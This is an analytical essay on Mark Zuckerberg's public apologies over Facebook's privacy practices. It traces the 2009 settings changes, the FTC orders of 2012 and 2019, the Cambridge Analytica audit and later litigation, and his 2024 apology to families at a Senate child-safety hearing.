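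Even a user who chose "Old Settings" every time lost some of her privacy. Facebook had created a category of "publicly available information", which covered her name, profile picture, gender, current city, networks, list of friends and the Pages she followed, such as a politician's or a campaign's. On the first screen, Facebook gave only the name and city as examples of this information and did not warn her that strangers could now see her friends.

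A list of friends can reveal a lot about a person. EFF cited an MIT study that predicted users' sexual orientation from their friends alone, and noted that Iranian protesters had organised on Facebook earlier that year.

Facebook replied that the overwhelming majority of users already showed all this information to everyone, and that very few had ever used the setting that kept their data from their friends' apps. The second claim was true, since only about 586,000 people, or roughly one user in 600, had used it to block those apps completely. But those people had cared enough to find the setting, and Facebook itself was calling its old privacy page confusing. Facebook soon let users hide their friend list from other users again, though not from apps, and it put the option where few would look, outside the main privacy settings.

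### "We just missed the mark"

The privacy group EPIC and several consumer organisations complained to the FTC on 17 December 2009. In April 2010, Facebook went further by telling users to make their interests, education, employer and hometown public or have them deleted from their profiles, and by letting three partner websites read visitors' Facebook profiles automatically.

After weeks of criticism, Zuckerberg responded in *The Washington Post* on 24 May. "Simply put, many of you thought our controls were too complex," he wrote. "We just missed the mark" (Prince, 2010, *Facebook CEO*). He promised that in the coming weeks Facebook would add controls that were "much simpler to use" and an easy way to turn off all third-party services (Paul, 2010, *Facebook CEO addresses privacy concerns*).

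This diagnosis was convenient for Facebook, because the controls were complicated but the main complaint was that it had taken some of them away. It had presented the December overhaul as a simplification too. *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits Privacy Gaffes* (Heussner, 2010) quotes Adam Ostrow, the editor of the technology site Mashable, as saying that Zuckerberg's article "really falls short of saying anything significant". Gizmodo's *Facebook CEO Admits They "Missed the Mark" On Privacy* called it a "near-apology" and predicted that Facebook would go back to eroding privacy once the fuss was over.

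Two days later, Zuckerberg announced the new controls. He was still blaming the presentation, telling reporters that "we just didn't communicate it well", according to The Next Web's *Facebook's New Privacy Controls* (2010). But the changes went well beyond presentation:

- One simple control set the audience for everything a user had posted, including old posts, and would also apply to future features.
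- Users could again hide their interests, education, employer, hometown and current city.
- Users could again stop Facebook from sharing their information with any app or outside website.

EFF called the changes "pretty good, though more is needed". Names, profile pictures, genders and networks stayed public, and apps could always get a user's list of friends. The partner websites still read profiles unless a user opted out. The full block on apps was all or nothing, so a user who wanted to play a single game couldn't use it. Facebook had forced everyone through a pop-up screen in April when it took privacy away, and EFF was disappointed that it did not promote the restored controls as aggressively.

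Zuckerberg's changes went beyond the faults he had admitted. His article suggested only that the settings page would be simpler, but users also regained several of the choices that Facebook had removed. The FTC still continued its investigation, which covered promises that Facebook had been making since 2007.

### The eight counts

The FTC announced a settlement with Facebook on Tuesday 29 November 2011, according to the agency's log of its Twitter posts that day (FTC, 2011). The Associated Press history in The Star mistakenly gives the date as 9 November. The settlement came with a complaint listing what the agency believed Facebook had done. The final version, the FTC's *Complaint* (2012), has eight counts.

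| Count | What Facebook told users | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They could limit their profile information to "Only Friends" | Apps that their friends used could get it anyway |
| 2 | The December 2009 changes gave them "more control" | The changes overrode existing choices, without adequate warning |
| 3 | They could keep certain information private | Facebook made information it already held public without their informed consent |
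| 4 | Apps would get only the information they needed to work | Until July 2010, many apps could get much more |
| 5 | Facebook did not share their information with advertisers | Until May 2010, advertisers often received the ID of a user who clicked on an ad |
| 6 | "Verified Apps" had passed a detailed review | Facebook checked their security no more than it checked other apps' |
| 7 | Nobody could see their photos and videos once they closed their account | Anyone with the web address of a photo or video could still open it |
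| 8 | Facebook complied with a US–EU agreement on data transfers | It did not give users the notice and choice that the agreement required |

Count 3 differs from the others because it alleges unfairness, which the FTC could establish without showing that Facebook had said anything false. It had only to show that Facebook changed the rules for information people had already handed over, and that the change was likely to cause them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

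The fourth count concerned the apps, mostly games and quizzes, that outside developers had been able to run on Facebook since May 2007. Facebook told users on its privacy pages that an app they authorised could access any information in their accounts "that it requires to work". But the FTC alleged that a quiz about a television show could often read a user's relationship status and get the web address of every photo and video she had uploaded. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) gives the example of a horoscope app that could see a user's photos and employer. To keep its promise, Facebook would have had to work out what each app needed or make developers request each item, but for three years it often gave apps unrestricted access.

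A user could avoid this by not installing apps, but that would not prevent the problem described in Count 1. Suppose Ann restricted her birthday and photos to "Only Friends", and her friend Ben installed a birthday reminder app. The app could read Ann's birthday, and often her photos, hometown and employer, even though she had never heard of it. She could prevent this with a setting on a separate page. But in one version, the link to that page offered control over "applications you use on Facebook", and Ann used none, so she had no reason to click it.

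Facebook's denials look worst on the advertising count. In April 2010 a company spokesman, Barry Schnitt, wrote that Facebook didn't share users' information with advertisers unless they told it to, and added, "Any assertion to the contrary is false. Period." According to the FTC, Facebook had been passing user IDs to advertisers since at least September 2008 and continued for seven weeks after Schnitt's post. An advertiser could use an ID to look up the person's real name. If it had aimed the ad at young gay men who had liked a particular medicine on Facebook, it could link all of those details to a named person. Zuckerberg later said that advertisers had received the IDs inadvertently, which is plausible, since the ID was part of the web address that a browser passed along after a click. If he was right, Schnitt had issued a flat denial without knowing whether it was true.

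Facebook had little to gain from some of the other broken promises. It gave the Verified Apps badge to about 254 apps and charged developers at most $375 each, so the badge brought in less than $100,000 in a year when Facebook's revenue was about $777 million. This looks more like carelessness than greed. Facebook had more to gain from letting apps have users' data, because developers wanted the data and their games and quizzes gave people reasons to use Facebook.

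No court tested any of these allegations. When the FTC announced the settlement, it noted that a complaint is not a finding that a company broke the law. Facebook admitted no violation, as is usual in such settlements, but it went further by stating in the agreement that it "expressly denies the allegations". One of the five commissioners, J. Thomas Rosch, voted against the final settlement partly because of this denial. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch* (2012), he argued that the FTC may settle only if it has reason to believe that a company broke the law, and that it weakens its own case by letting the company deny it. The majority replied in the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012) that its belief rested on evidence from an extensive investigation, regardless of Facebook's denial. The majority is right about the evidence, but it evidently took Rosch's point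 seriously, because it added that it would strongly disfavour such denials in future.

### Zuckerberg's essay

On the day of the announcement, Zuckerberg (2011) gave users his own account in *Our Commitment to the Facebook Community*. He began with the founding of Facebook and the importance of control, and wrote that "we have a good history" on both transparency and control. In the fifth paragraph, he wrote, "I'm the first to admit that we've made a bunch of mistakes." He had used the same phrase eighteen months earlier in an email to the blogger Robert Scoble.

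One of the two mistakes he named, Beacon, was not among the FTC's eight counts. The other was "poor execution as we transitioned our privacy model two years ago", meaning the December 2009 change. "Execution" implies that the plan was sound, but the FTC objected to the plan itself, which was to make information public after people had chosen to hide it. The harm he mentioned was to Facebook, whose mistakes had "often overshadowed much of the good work we've done".

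Zuckerberg first mentioned the FTC in his ninth paragraph, between a remark about regulators in general and a reference to similar agreements with Google and Twitter. He never told readers that the agency had accused Facebook of deceiving them. He wrote of "concerns the FTC raised" and described the settlement as a formal promise to keep doing "the things we've always tried to do".

He did answer two counts directly, writing that Facebook had cancelled Verified Apps in December 2009 and had stopped advertisers from receiving user IDs in May 2010. Both answers matched the FTC's dates, and it was fair to tell users that these faults were in the past. But his answer about user IDs effectively conceded an allegation that his company had formally denied.

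He did not address the first count. His list of more than 20 new privacy tools and resources included a screen that gave users "clear control over what an app can do anytime you add one". The screen covered only the apps a user installed herself, not those her friends installed.

Zuckerberg may have been cautious for legal reasons. The settlement left users free to sue Facebook under other laws, and a frank confession could have helped them. That would excuse his silence on the details better than the claim that Facebook had always tried to do what the FTC was now ordering. In *Mark Zuckerberg is sorry ... again and again*, Segall (2011) cited a count by the technology blog All Things D that 10 of his 25 posts on the company's blog had been explanations or apologies. By 2011 readers had reason to want more than another such post, and the settlement provided it.

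### What the order required

The FTC finalized the order without changes in August 2012. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) sets out these main terms:

- **Honesty.** Facebook must not misrepresent "in any manner, expressly or by implication" how private or secure it keeps people's information. This includes how far users can control it and how much of it outsiders can get.
- **Consent.** Before sharing a user's private information with outsiders in a way that materially exceeds her settings, Facebook must tell her so clearly, outside the privacy policy, and get her express agreement.
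- **Deletion.** Outsiders must lose access to information on Facebook's servers within 30 days after a user deletes it, with a few exceptions.
- **A privacy programme.** Facebook must put named employees in charge of finding privacy risks in new and existing products, and must test its safeguards.
- **Outside assessments.** An independent professional must report on that programme after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years.

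The order lasts until at least July 2032, and a new federal complaint alleging a breach can restart the 20 years.

Facebook paid nothing because this was a first offence. If it broke the order, it could face fines of up to $16,000 per violation per day, a threat it "did not face in December 2009", as the FTC's *Letters to Commenters* (2012) noted.

This made the order a costly commitment, which none of Zuckerberg's apologies had been. His Beacon promises covered one product, and the Beacon settlement banned only a program with that name. The FTC's order applied to "any product or service", so Facebook could not escape it by launching the same thing under a new name. The order would also have stopped the worst of the December 2009 change, because Facebook would have had to ask users before opening their hidden friend lists to outsiders.

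The order also had weaknesses. It did not forbid Facebook to give apps data about their users' friends. On its face, it let Facebook continue as long as the company was honest about this and stayed within each user's settings. Rosch's other objection was that the order might not cover misleading statements by the apps themselves. He cited a *Washington Post* app that offered to share a user's reading with "only me" but still showed it to the app's other users. The majority answered that a statement by Facebook about an app could count as Facebook's own promise.

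Detecting a breach was harder than punishing one. Facebook would choose the outside assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. It had to send the FTC the first assessment automatically, but kept later ones on file unless the agency asked for them. EPIC wanted the assessments published as far as possible, according to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, and another commenter wanted random, unannounced audits. The FTC adopted neither proposal. It replied to the second that it monitored companies itself and did not have to wait for an audit before acting. Users could not enforce the order because individuals have no right to sue under the law the FTC relied on, so enforcement depended on how closely the agency monitored Facebook.

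Still, the order set a written standard for Facebook's later conduct, which made a dispute about broken promises much easier to settle. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), which alleged that Facebook had breached the order, could cite Count 1 and accuse the company of "the very same conduct".

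## The 2018 apology for Cambridge Analytica

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, built a personality quiz for Facebook. Zuckerberg later said about 300,000 people installed it, and through them Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people. Most of the 87 million had never seen the quiz. Like Ann, whose friend Ben installed the birthday app, they had their data collected through a friend, a practice the FTC had complained about in 2011.

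### How 300,000 people exposed 87 million

When a user approved an app's request for information, Facebook treated her approval as covering her friends' information too. In its 2019 complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice listed about 30 kinds of friends' data that apps could collect, including birthdays, photos, work history and the pages a person had "liked". Facebook shared most of these by default, and very few people had changed the setting to prevent it.

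Kogan therefore got about 290 profiles for each person who took the quiz. He sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The firm used it to build psychological profiles of voters (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). These probably didn't change many votes, but that doesn't affect whether Facebook had been honest with its users about who could get their data.

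When the story broke in 2018, one of Facebook's lawyers objected to newspapers calling it a data breach. He had a point, because nobody had stolen a password or broken into a server. Kogan had collected the data through a system that Facebook built for that purpose, though he violated Facebook's rules by selling it.

### The promise of 2014

Facebook's managers saw the danger of giving apps friends' data before Kogan sold any. By August 2013 they had decided to stop the practice because, according to an internal document, users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. The next month, Facebook checked a set of apps and found one that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. One employee said the company was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

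Advertising money influenced which developers kept their access. According to the Justice Department, Facebook at one point in 2013 considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm they needed the data.

Zuckerberg announced the change at Facebook's developer conference on 30 April 2014. He said people were sometimes surprised when a friend shared their data with an app, so now "everyone has to choose to share their own data with an app themselves". This was a better promise than most of those he made while apologising, because it was specific, no scandal had forced him to make it, and it was bound to annoy developers.

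Facebook kept the promise late and incompletely. Apps that were already on the platform could collect friends' data for another year, which Facebook told their developers but not its users. It closed the old system on 30 April 2015, and most developers lost access. But it privately exempted more than two dozen, including games, retail and technology companies and the makers of dating apps. Some kept access for months and others for years. Facebook had given a few of them access as a test and didn't remove it until June 2018, two months after Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica.

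The year's delay probably did more harm than the exemptions. Kogan signed his contract with Cambridge Analytica's parent company in June 2014, five weeks after the announcement, and he could still collect friends' data because he already had an app on the platform. If Facebook had immediately made the change Zuckerberg described on stage, Kogan could not have collected data on most of the 87 million people.

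### What Facebook knew from 2015

In December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data from Kogan to help Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Facebook banned Kogan's app and told him and the firm to delete the data. Both certified that they had. Facebook took their word for it and did not tell the people whose data Kogan had sold.

Facebook did not tell its investors either. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell shareholders, alleged in 2019 that for more than two years Facebook had described misuse of user data as something that might happen, when it knew the misuse had already happened. Facebook paid $100 million to settle the case without admitting the allegations.

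It is harder to establish what Zuckerberg himself knew. When the SEC questioned him in 2019, it emerged that he had deleted a mention of Cambridge Analytica from his script for a 2017 video, according to Kint (2026) in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*. Kint, who runs a trade association of publishers that compete with Meta for advertising, reads the deletion as a sign of concealment. It suggests that Zuckerberg knew the firm's name in 2017, well before the scandal, but doesn't show that he knew the firm had kept the data.

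### "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry"

On 17 March 2018 *The New York Times* and *The Observer* reported that Cambridge Analytica still had data it had promised to delete. Zuckerberg said nothing in public for four days. He then published a post that listed fixes, in which he wrote that Facebook had years earlier taken the most important steps to prevent a repetition. He meant the 2014 change, from which some developers were still exempt. The post did not contain the word "sorry", but he apologised on CNN that evening, saying, "I'm really sorry that this happened."

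Zuckerberg made his fullest apology on 10 April, before a joint hearing of two Senate committees. He said Facebook had not done enough to stop people using its tools for harm and had not taken "a broad enough view of our responsibility". He called this his own mistake and said he was sorry. He added that he had started Facebook, still ran it and was "responsible for what happens here", according to CJR's *The Mark Zuckerberg Congressional Apology Tour rolls on* (2018).

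Zuckerberg took more personal blame in this apology than in any earlier one, but the fault he admitted was naivety about what other people might do with Facebook's tools. CJR found this frustrating because dozens of researchers had warned him of the dangers for years. By 2013 Facebook's own staff had also warned him, or at least each other. He did not admit that Facebook had misled people about their privacy settings, which became the government's main charge a year later.

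Don Graham, a former publisher of *The Washington Post* and an early mentor to Zuckerberg, wrote that Facebook would keep any promise Zuckerberg made for it, or at least "try as hard as it can". But Senator Richard Blumenthal told MSNBC on the morning of the hearing that "the days of 'trust me' for Mark Zuckerberg are over", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Highlights of Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress* (2018).

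The promises that Zuckerberg and Facebook made that spring give a fair test of who was right:

- **An audit of apps.** Facebook would investigate every app that had been able to get large amounts of data before the 2014 change, ban any developer who had misused it, and tell the people affected.
- **Less data for developers.** An app would lose access to a user's data if she had not used it for three months, and new apps would get less to begin with.
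- **A bounty.** Facebook would pay up to $40,000 to anyone who reported an app that was misusing data.
- **A "Clear History" tool.** Users would be able to see and clear the information that other websites and apps sent to Facebook about them. Zuckerberg announced this on 1 May, after the hearings.
- **More safety staff.** More than 20,000 people would work on security and content review by the end of 2018.
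- **Rules for political advertising.** Facebook would support the Honest Ads Act, a bill to make online platforms disclose who pays for political ads.

### What the app audit could not find

The audit was the main promise because it was supposed to establish whether Cambridge Analytica was an isolated case or one of many. When Senator Chuck Grassley asked how many other apps had misused data, Zuckerberg said he did not know and that Facebook was investigating "tens of thousands of apps".

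Facebook investigated many apps, and had suspended about 200 by May 2018 and more than 400 by August. In September 2019 it said it had suspended tens of thousands, from about 400 developers. According to court papers later filed in Massachusetts, the total was 69,000, but Facebook had suspended most of those because their developers did not answer its questions. It had flagged about 10,000 for possible misuse.

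Suspending an app in 2018 did nothing about the data it had collected in 2013. Facebook had kept no organised record of what data it gave to whom. According to the Justice Department, the company could not determine where most of the data had gone or how developers had used it. An internal report on the audit, which Meta fought to keep sealed, came out in litigation five years later. According to Kint, it showed that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had access to user data.

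New Mexico challenged the audit at trial in September 2026. A former Facebook employee testified that executives' anger about the cost, and pressure to finish, had weakened the audit (Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*). The jury found that Facebook had misled the public about the audit and counted over two million violations of state law on that point alone (ABC News' *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026)).

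Judge Francis Mathew went further in October. Smalley reports that he called the investigation "willfully ineffective" and found that Facebook was "aware at the time it made the promises" that it could neither investigate so thoroughly nor enforce deletion.

Meta is appealing. At the trial, its lawyers argued that the state's evidence was out of date and that in five years New Mexico had found only one other data breach (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). But Facebook had not kept good records, so one would expect few known cases whether such breaches were rare or common.

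### What became of the other promises

Facebook did limit what new apps could get and introduced the three-month cut-off, but the cut-off did not always work. In July 2020 Facebook disclosed that about 5,000 developers had continued to receive data from people who had stopped using their apps, and said it had fixed the fault the day after finding it. According to Courthouse News, the FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken its 2018 promise in this way until mid-2020. This looks like an engineering mistake, and Facebook deserves some credit for reporting it. Still, nobody there noticed for two years that one of its central fixes was partly failing.

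Facebook said the history tool would take a few months to build. It reached users in Ireland, South Korea and Spain in August 2019 and everyone else in January 2020, 20 months after the announcement. By then Facebook had renamed it "Off-Facebook Activity", which was more accurate because the tool disconnected the information from a user's account but did not delete it. Other companies kept sending the data, as Beacon's partners had after users switched Beacon off. The tool was still an improvement, because a user could now look up which businesses had reported on her. In 2007, Berteau had discovered this only by examining the traffic leaving his own computer.

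Facebook beat its staffing target. It counted about 30,000 people working on safety and security by the end of 2018, though many of them worked for contractors. A rich company can easily keep a promise to hire, and headcount is a poor guide to whether users became safer.

In May 2018, without waiting for Congress to act, Facebook began labelling American political ads with their buyers' names and opened a public archive of the ads. Congress did not pass the Honest Ads Act, so Facebook never had to comply with the bill it had supported. Meta is now challenging a Washington state disclosure law that does bind it. It won a pause on an order to comply fully with that law while it asks the Supreme Court to decide whether the law is constitutional, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*. Its 2018 endorsement is therefore weak evidence that it wants to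 be regulated, although a company can consistently favour a single federal rule and oppose varying state ones.

### "The very same conduct"

The FTC opened an investigation within days of the scandal. In July 2019 the Justice Department filed the resulting complaint on the FTC's behalf, alleging that Facebook had violated the 2012 order in five ways and federal law in one.

The central allegation was that Facebook had gone back to misrepresenting users' control over their data after promising the FTC not to. Around the time of the settlement, it had added a warning to its privacy page that friends could share a user's information with apps. It removed the warning about four months after the order took effect, while apps continued to collect friends' data. It then launched two tools, Privacy Shortcuts and Privacy Checkup, meant to help people choose who saw their posts. Facebook didn't disclose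 in either tool that apps could still get posts meant only for friends. The Justice Department argued that Facebook knew or should have known that this broke the order, because it was "the very same conduct" that the FTC had called deceptive in its first complaint.

This is the clearest case in Zuckerberg's record of a fault recurring, because the product, the data and the obscure setting were all the same. Whether Beacon repeated the fault in News Feed is debatable, since the two products worked differently. Facebook's best defense is that the 2012 order let it give apps friends' data as long as it was honest about doing so, and that the warning, while it lasted, was an attempt at honesty.

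Two of the other allegations concerned Facebook's conduct while Zuckerberg was apologising. In April 2018, the month of his testimony, the company published a data policy implying that face recognition was off unless a user turned it on, though it was on by default for about 60 million people. From later that month until November, Facebook also asked users for phone numbers to secure their accounts without telling them it would use the numbers for advertising.

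The complaint also explains why the safeguards in the 2012 order had not worked. Facebook hired outside assessors and claimed in their reports to have controls for catching developers who misused data. But Facebook did not tell the assessors that its punishment for breaking the rules depended partly on how much money a developer brought in. Journalists and a whistleblower, rather than the assessors, exposed Cambridge Analytica six years into this arrangement, which was meant to make Facebook check its own risks.

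### Five billion dollars and a privacy committee

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC (2019) described as almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere. The fine was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, or 33 days' worth. Facebook's shares rose on the day the press first reported the figure, though investors had known for months that a large fine was coming.

The settlement also changed who made decisions about privacy. Its main terms, which a federal court approved in April 2020, run for 20 years:

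- **A privacy committee.** Independent directors, whom a separate nominating committee chooses, oversee privacy on the board. Only a supermajority of the board can dismiss them.
- **Compliance officers.** They run the privacy programme, and only the committee can remove them.
- **Personal certification.** Zuckerberg must certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme complies with the order. He faces civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely.
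- **A stronger assessor.** The outside assessor must gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can remove it.
- **Reviews in advance.** The company must assess the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, including on Instagram and WhatsApp.

These terms addressed several weaknesses in the 2012 order. The FTC said the committee ended Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. That is partly true, because he cannot sit on the committee or fire its compliance officers. But the committee's members come from the board, which shareholders elect, and he holds most of the votes, so he can block anyone from joining it.

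The FTC's three Republican commissioners approved the settlement and its two Democrats voted against it. Joseph Simons, the chairman, said the aim was both to punish Facebook and to change its "entire privacy culture." The FTC's staff wrote in a blog post that the agency could "probably not" have won a bigger penalty in court. They argued that judges compare a penalty with earlier ones, and that no earlier privacy penalty was nearly as large. A trial would also have taken years, during which the 2012 order would have stayed unchanged.

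Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that the settlement did not change Facebook's incentives. The company made money by collecting as much data as it could, and under the new order it could still decide for itself how much to collect, as long as it documented the decision. He also thought Facebook might have gained more than $5 billion from its violations. The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, would have taken both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. She found the penalty too small and wanted limits on what the company could collect, use and share.

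Both dissenters attacked the legal release that Facebook got in return. It covered violations of the 2012 order that the FTC had not yet identified, and it protected Facebook's executives, including Zuckerberg, whom the FTC had not charged. This was their strongest point, because although the majority could reasonably prefer a guaranteed $5 billion to the risk of a trial, it is much harder to see why the public should forgive violations that nobody had investigated. Chopra was also right about incentives, though a court enforcing a promise about honesty might not have been willing to rewrite Facebook's business model.

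### The FTC's second attempt, in 2023

The new system did detect problems. In May 2023 the FTC said that the independent assessor had found "several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy program" serious enough to "pose substantial risks to the public", as IAPP's *FTC moves to ban Meta from profiting off data of users* reports. The FTC also alleged that the company had broken the three-month promise and had misled parents about Messenger Kids, a chat app for children. Parents were supposed to approve every contact, but children could join group chats and video calls with unapproved people.

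The FTC proposed to rewrite the 2020 order rather than seek another fine. The changes would bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from launching any new product until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no gaps. The commissioners voted 3–0 to start the process, but one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, doubted that the ban on using minors' data had enough to do with the original violations, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*. Meta called the allegations about its privacy programme "without merit" (MediaPost's *Meta Can't Halt FTC Bid To Restrict Use Of Teens' Data*).

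Since then the two sides have argued mostly about who may change the order. Meta sued, arguing that only a court could, and Judge Timothy Kelly ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction to intervene. At a hearing before the FTC (2024), Bedoya asked why Facebook's 2011 consent to later changes did not still apply. Meta's lawyer answered that the 2012 order had clearly stated that consent, but the 2020 order that replaced it did not.

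On 16 May 2025 a federal appeals court reversed Kelly's decision (Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025)). It held that the terms of the FTC's order had in effect become part of the order issued by Kelly's court, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The case went back to Kelly, and Meta's lawyer has since told him that his court alone has authority over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

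No court has yet decided whether the 2023 allegations are true. Meta is entitled to insist on the terms it agreed to, and the FTC's proposal was very broad. But Meta has been able to spend more than three years disputing who should hear the complaint, which shows a weakness in even the toughest consent order.

### Shareholders, states and New Mexico

Cambridge Analytica led to private lawsuits and state cases as well as federal ones, and some of them are still going.

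| Who brought the case | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Settled in 2019 | $5 billion |
| SEC | Settled in 2019 | $100 million |
| Facebook users (class action) | Settled in 2022 | $725 million |
| Shareholders, in Delaware | Settled in July 2025 | $190 million |
| 46 states and two territories | Settled in August 2026 | $459 million |
| New Mexico | Judgment in October 2026; Meta is appealing | $25 billion |
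| Shareholders, in California | Continuing, after the Supreme Court dismissed Meta's appeal in 2024 | None yet |
| District of Columbia | An appeals court revived the case in 2025 | None yet |

The Delaware shareholders sued Facebook's directors on the company's behalf, seeking about $8 billion. They alleged that the board had paid the FTC billions more than necessary in exchange for keeping Zuckerberg out of the case, the same protection the two dissenting commissioners had criticised. The directors settled after the first day of the trial, before a key board member was due to testify, so no judge ruled on whether the board had made such a bargain. Earlier in the case, the court had sanctioned Sheryl Sandberg, who, according to Kint, had erased messages from a personal email account she kept under a pseudonym.

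In February 2023, soon after the class action settlement, the judge sanctioned Facebook and its law firm for what he called a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct the users' lawyers. This conduct was hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's statement to the Senate that he was responsible for what happened at Facebook, even though companies are entitled to defend themselves vigorously.

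New Mexico is the only state that took Facebook to trial. The jury found 43,899,720 violations of state consumer law in a state of just over two million people. Hendricks (2026) calculated in *Potential $219 billion penalty* that the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation would have totaled about $219 billion. The state asked for between $35 billion and $45 billion, and Judge Mathew awarded $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

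Only part of that sum is for privacy. The jury found that Facebook had wilfully lied 26 times, including about hate speech and misinformation (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). Jurors rejected one of the state's claims, about whether Facebook removed harmful content as it said it did. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt "to impose a tax on speech", according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). That argument has some force where the state objected to how Facebook moderated posts, but much less where Facebook made factual statements about who could get its users' data.

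The award is five times the penalty that the FTC's staff thought no court would exceed, and it went to one small state. The staff may still have been right in 2019, since their settlement has given later judges a much higher figure for comparison, and an appeals court could reduce this award. Interest at 15% adds about $3.75 billion a year until Meta pays or wins on appeal.

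## The 2024 apology to families at the Senate hearing

On 31 January 2024 Zuckerberg apologised to families at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. The families were sitting behind him, and many held photographs of children they had lost. Zuckerberg had agreed to testify alongside the heads of TikTok, X, Snap and Discord, three of whom appeared only under subpoena. He had also apologised to Congress in 2018, for a misuse of data that most of the people affected had never noticed.

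### What Meta's own staff had found

Much of the senators' evidence came from inside Meta. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of internal documents, including Instagram's research on teenagers. One passage read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another, teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression.

On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to Congress, Arturo Bejar emailed Zuckerberg on the same subject, according to Ortutay (2023). Bejar had led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, after his teenage daughter and her friends had repeatedly faced sexual advances and harassment online. In his *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he said that almost all of his earlier work was gone. By 2019, teenagers could no longer use a tool his team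 had built, which asked them what was happening to them and offered help based on their answers. Of the 13- and 14-year-olds who started its questions, 82% had finished them.

The email compared what users told Instagram in surveys with what they reported through its official channels. Each week 51% of users had a bad experience, but only 1% of those reported the post or message, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down, or about one in every 10,000 users. Among users aged 13 to 15, 21.8% said someone had bullied them in the past week and 24.4% had received unwanted sexual advances. Instagram's researchers later lowered the second figure to 13%.

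Zuckerberg never replied to Bejar's email, and Bejar could not remember him failing to reply before. Bejar told a Senate subcommittee about the email in November 2023. Senators then wrote to Meta asking for its executives' messages about child-safety staffing (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023).

In August 2021 Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, warned in messages made public just before the hearing that the company was "not on track to succeed for our core well-being topics" and that a lack of investment was holding it back. He supported a request for 45 to 84 more engineers. One of his staff later wrote that the request had "lost out to the various other pressures and priorities".

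The committee released no reply from Zuckerberg, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff* (2024), so his reasons are unknown. Meta could easily have afforded the request, though every large company refuses some requests for staff. Blumenthal estimated that 84 engineers would have cost about $50 million in a quarter when Meta earned $9.2 billion. Almost $600,000 per engineer sounds more like a year's cost than a quarter's, so the engineers would probably have cost well below the half a per cent of profits he implied.

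### "Would you like to do so now?"

Press reports differ on the wording of Zuckerberg's apology, partly because he had turned away from his microphone, as News From The States explained. The best text is the official U.S. Senate record, *Senate Hearing 118-497*.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, read out the leaked findings and then figures from Bejar. One of Bejar's figures was 24% for unwanted sexual advances, apparently the estimate that the researchers had since lowered. Hawley asked whom Zuckerberg had fired over this, and Zuckerberg would not answer. When Hawley asked whether he had compensated any of the victims, Zuckerberg said, "I don't believe so."

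Hawley then asked Zuckerberg whether he had apologised to the victims, and whether he would like to do so now. Zuckerberg answered each question with one word before Hawley cut in. Hawley reminded him that the families were in the room and that he was on national television, then asked whether he would apologise "for what you've done to these good people".

Zuckerberg stood, turned to the families and said, "I'm sorry for everything that you've all gone through." He called their experiences terrible and said nobody should have to suffer what they had. "This is why we invest so much," he said, adding that Meta would continue its "industry-leading efforts" to make sure nobody else had to suffer the same things.

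*Mark Zuckerberg just stood up in congress and apologized to the families* (Confino, 2024) and *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg apologizes to families of kids harmed online* (Haslett, Shakya and Worley, 2024) both start their quotations after "I'm sorry", leaving out the most important words. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg apologizes to parents at US Senate social media hearing* (Reuters, 2024) includes the phrase but quotes him as promising "industry-wide efforts", where the official record has "industry-leading". The Reuters version would have been a commitment to work with other companies, whereas "industry-leading" is praise for his own. A commercial transcript, *Senate Hearing with CEOs of Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and Discord* (Rev, 2024), matches the official record, and Zuckerberg used "industry-leading" several times that day, so Reuters probably misheard.

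Hawley next asked whether Zuckerberg would take personal responsibility, and whether he would set up a compensation fund with his own money. Zuckerberg answered that these were "complicated issues" and that his job was to build good tools, and he never agreed to pay anything.

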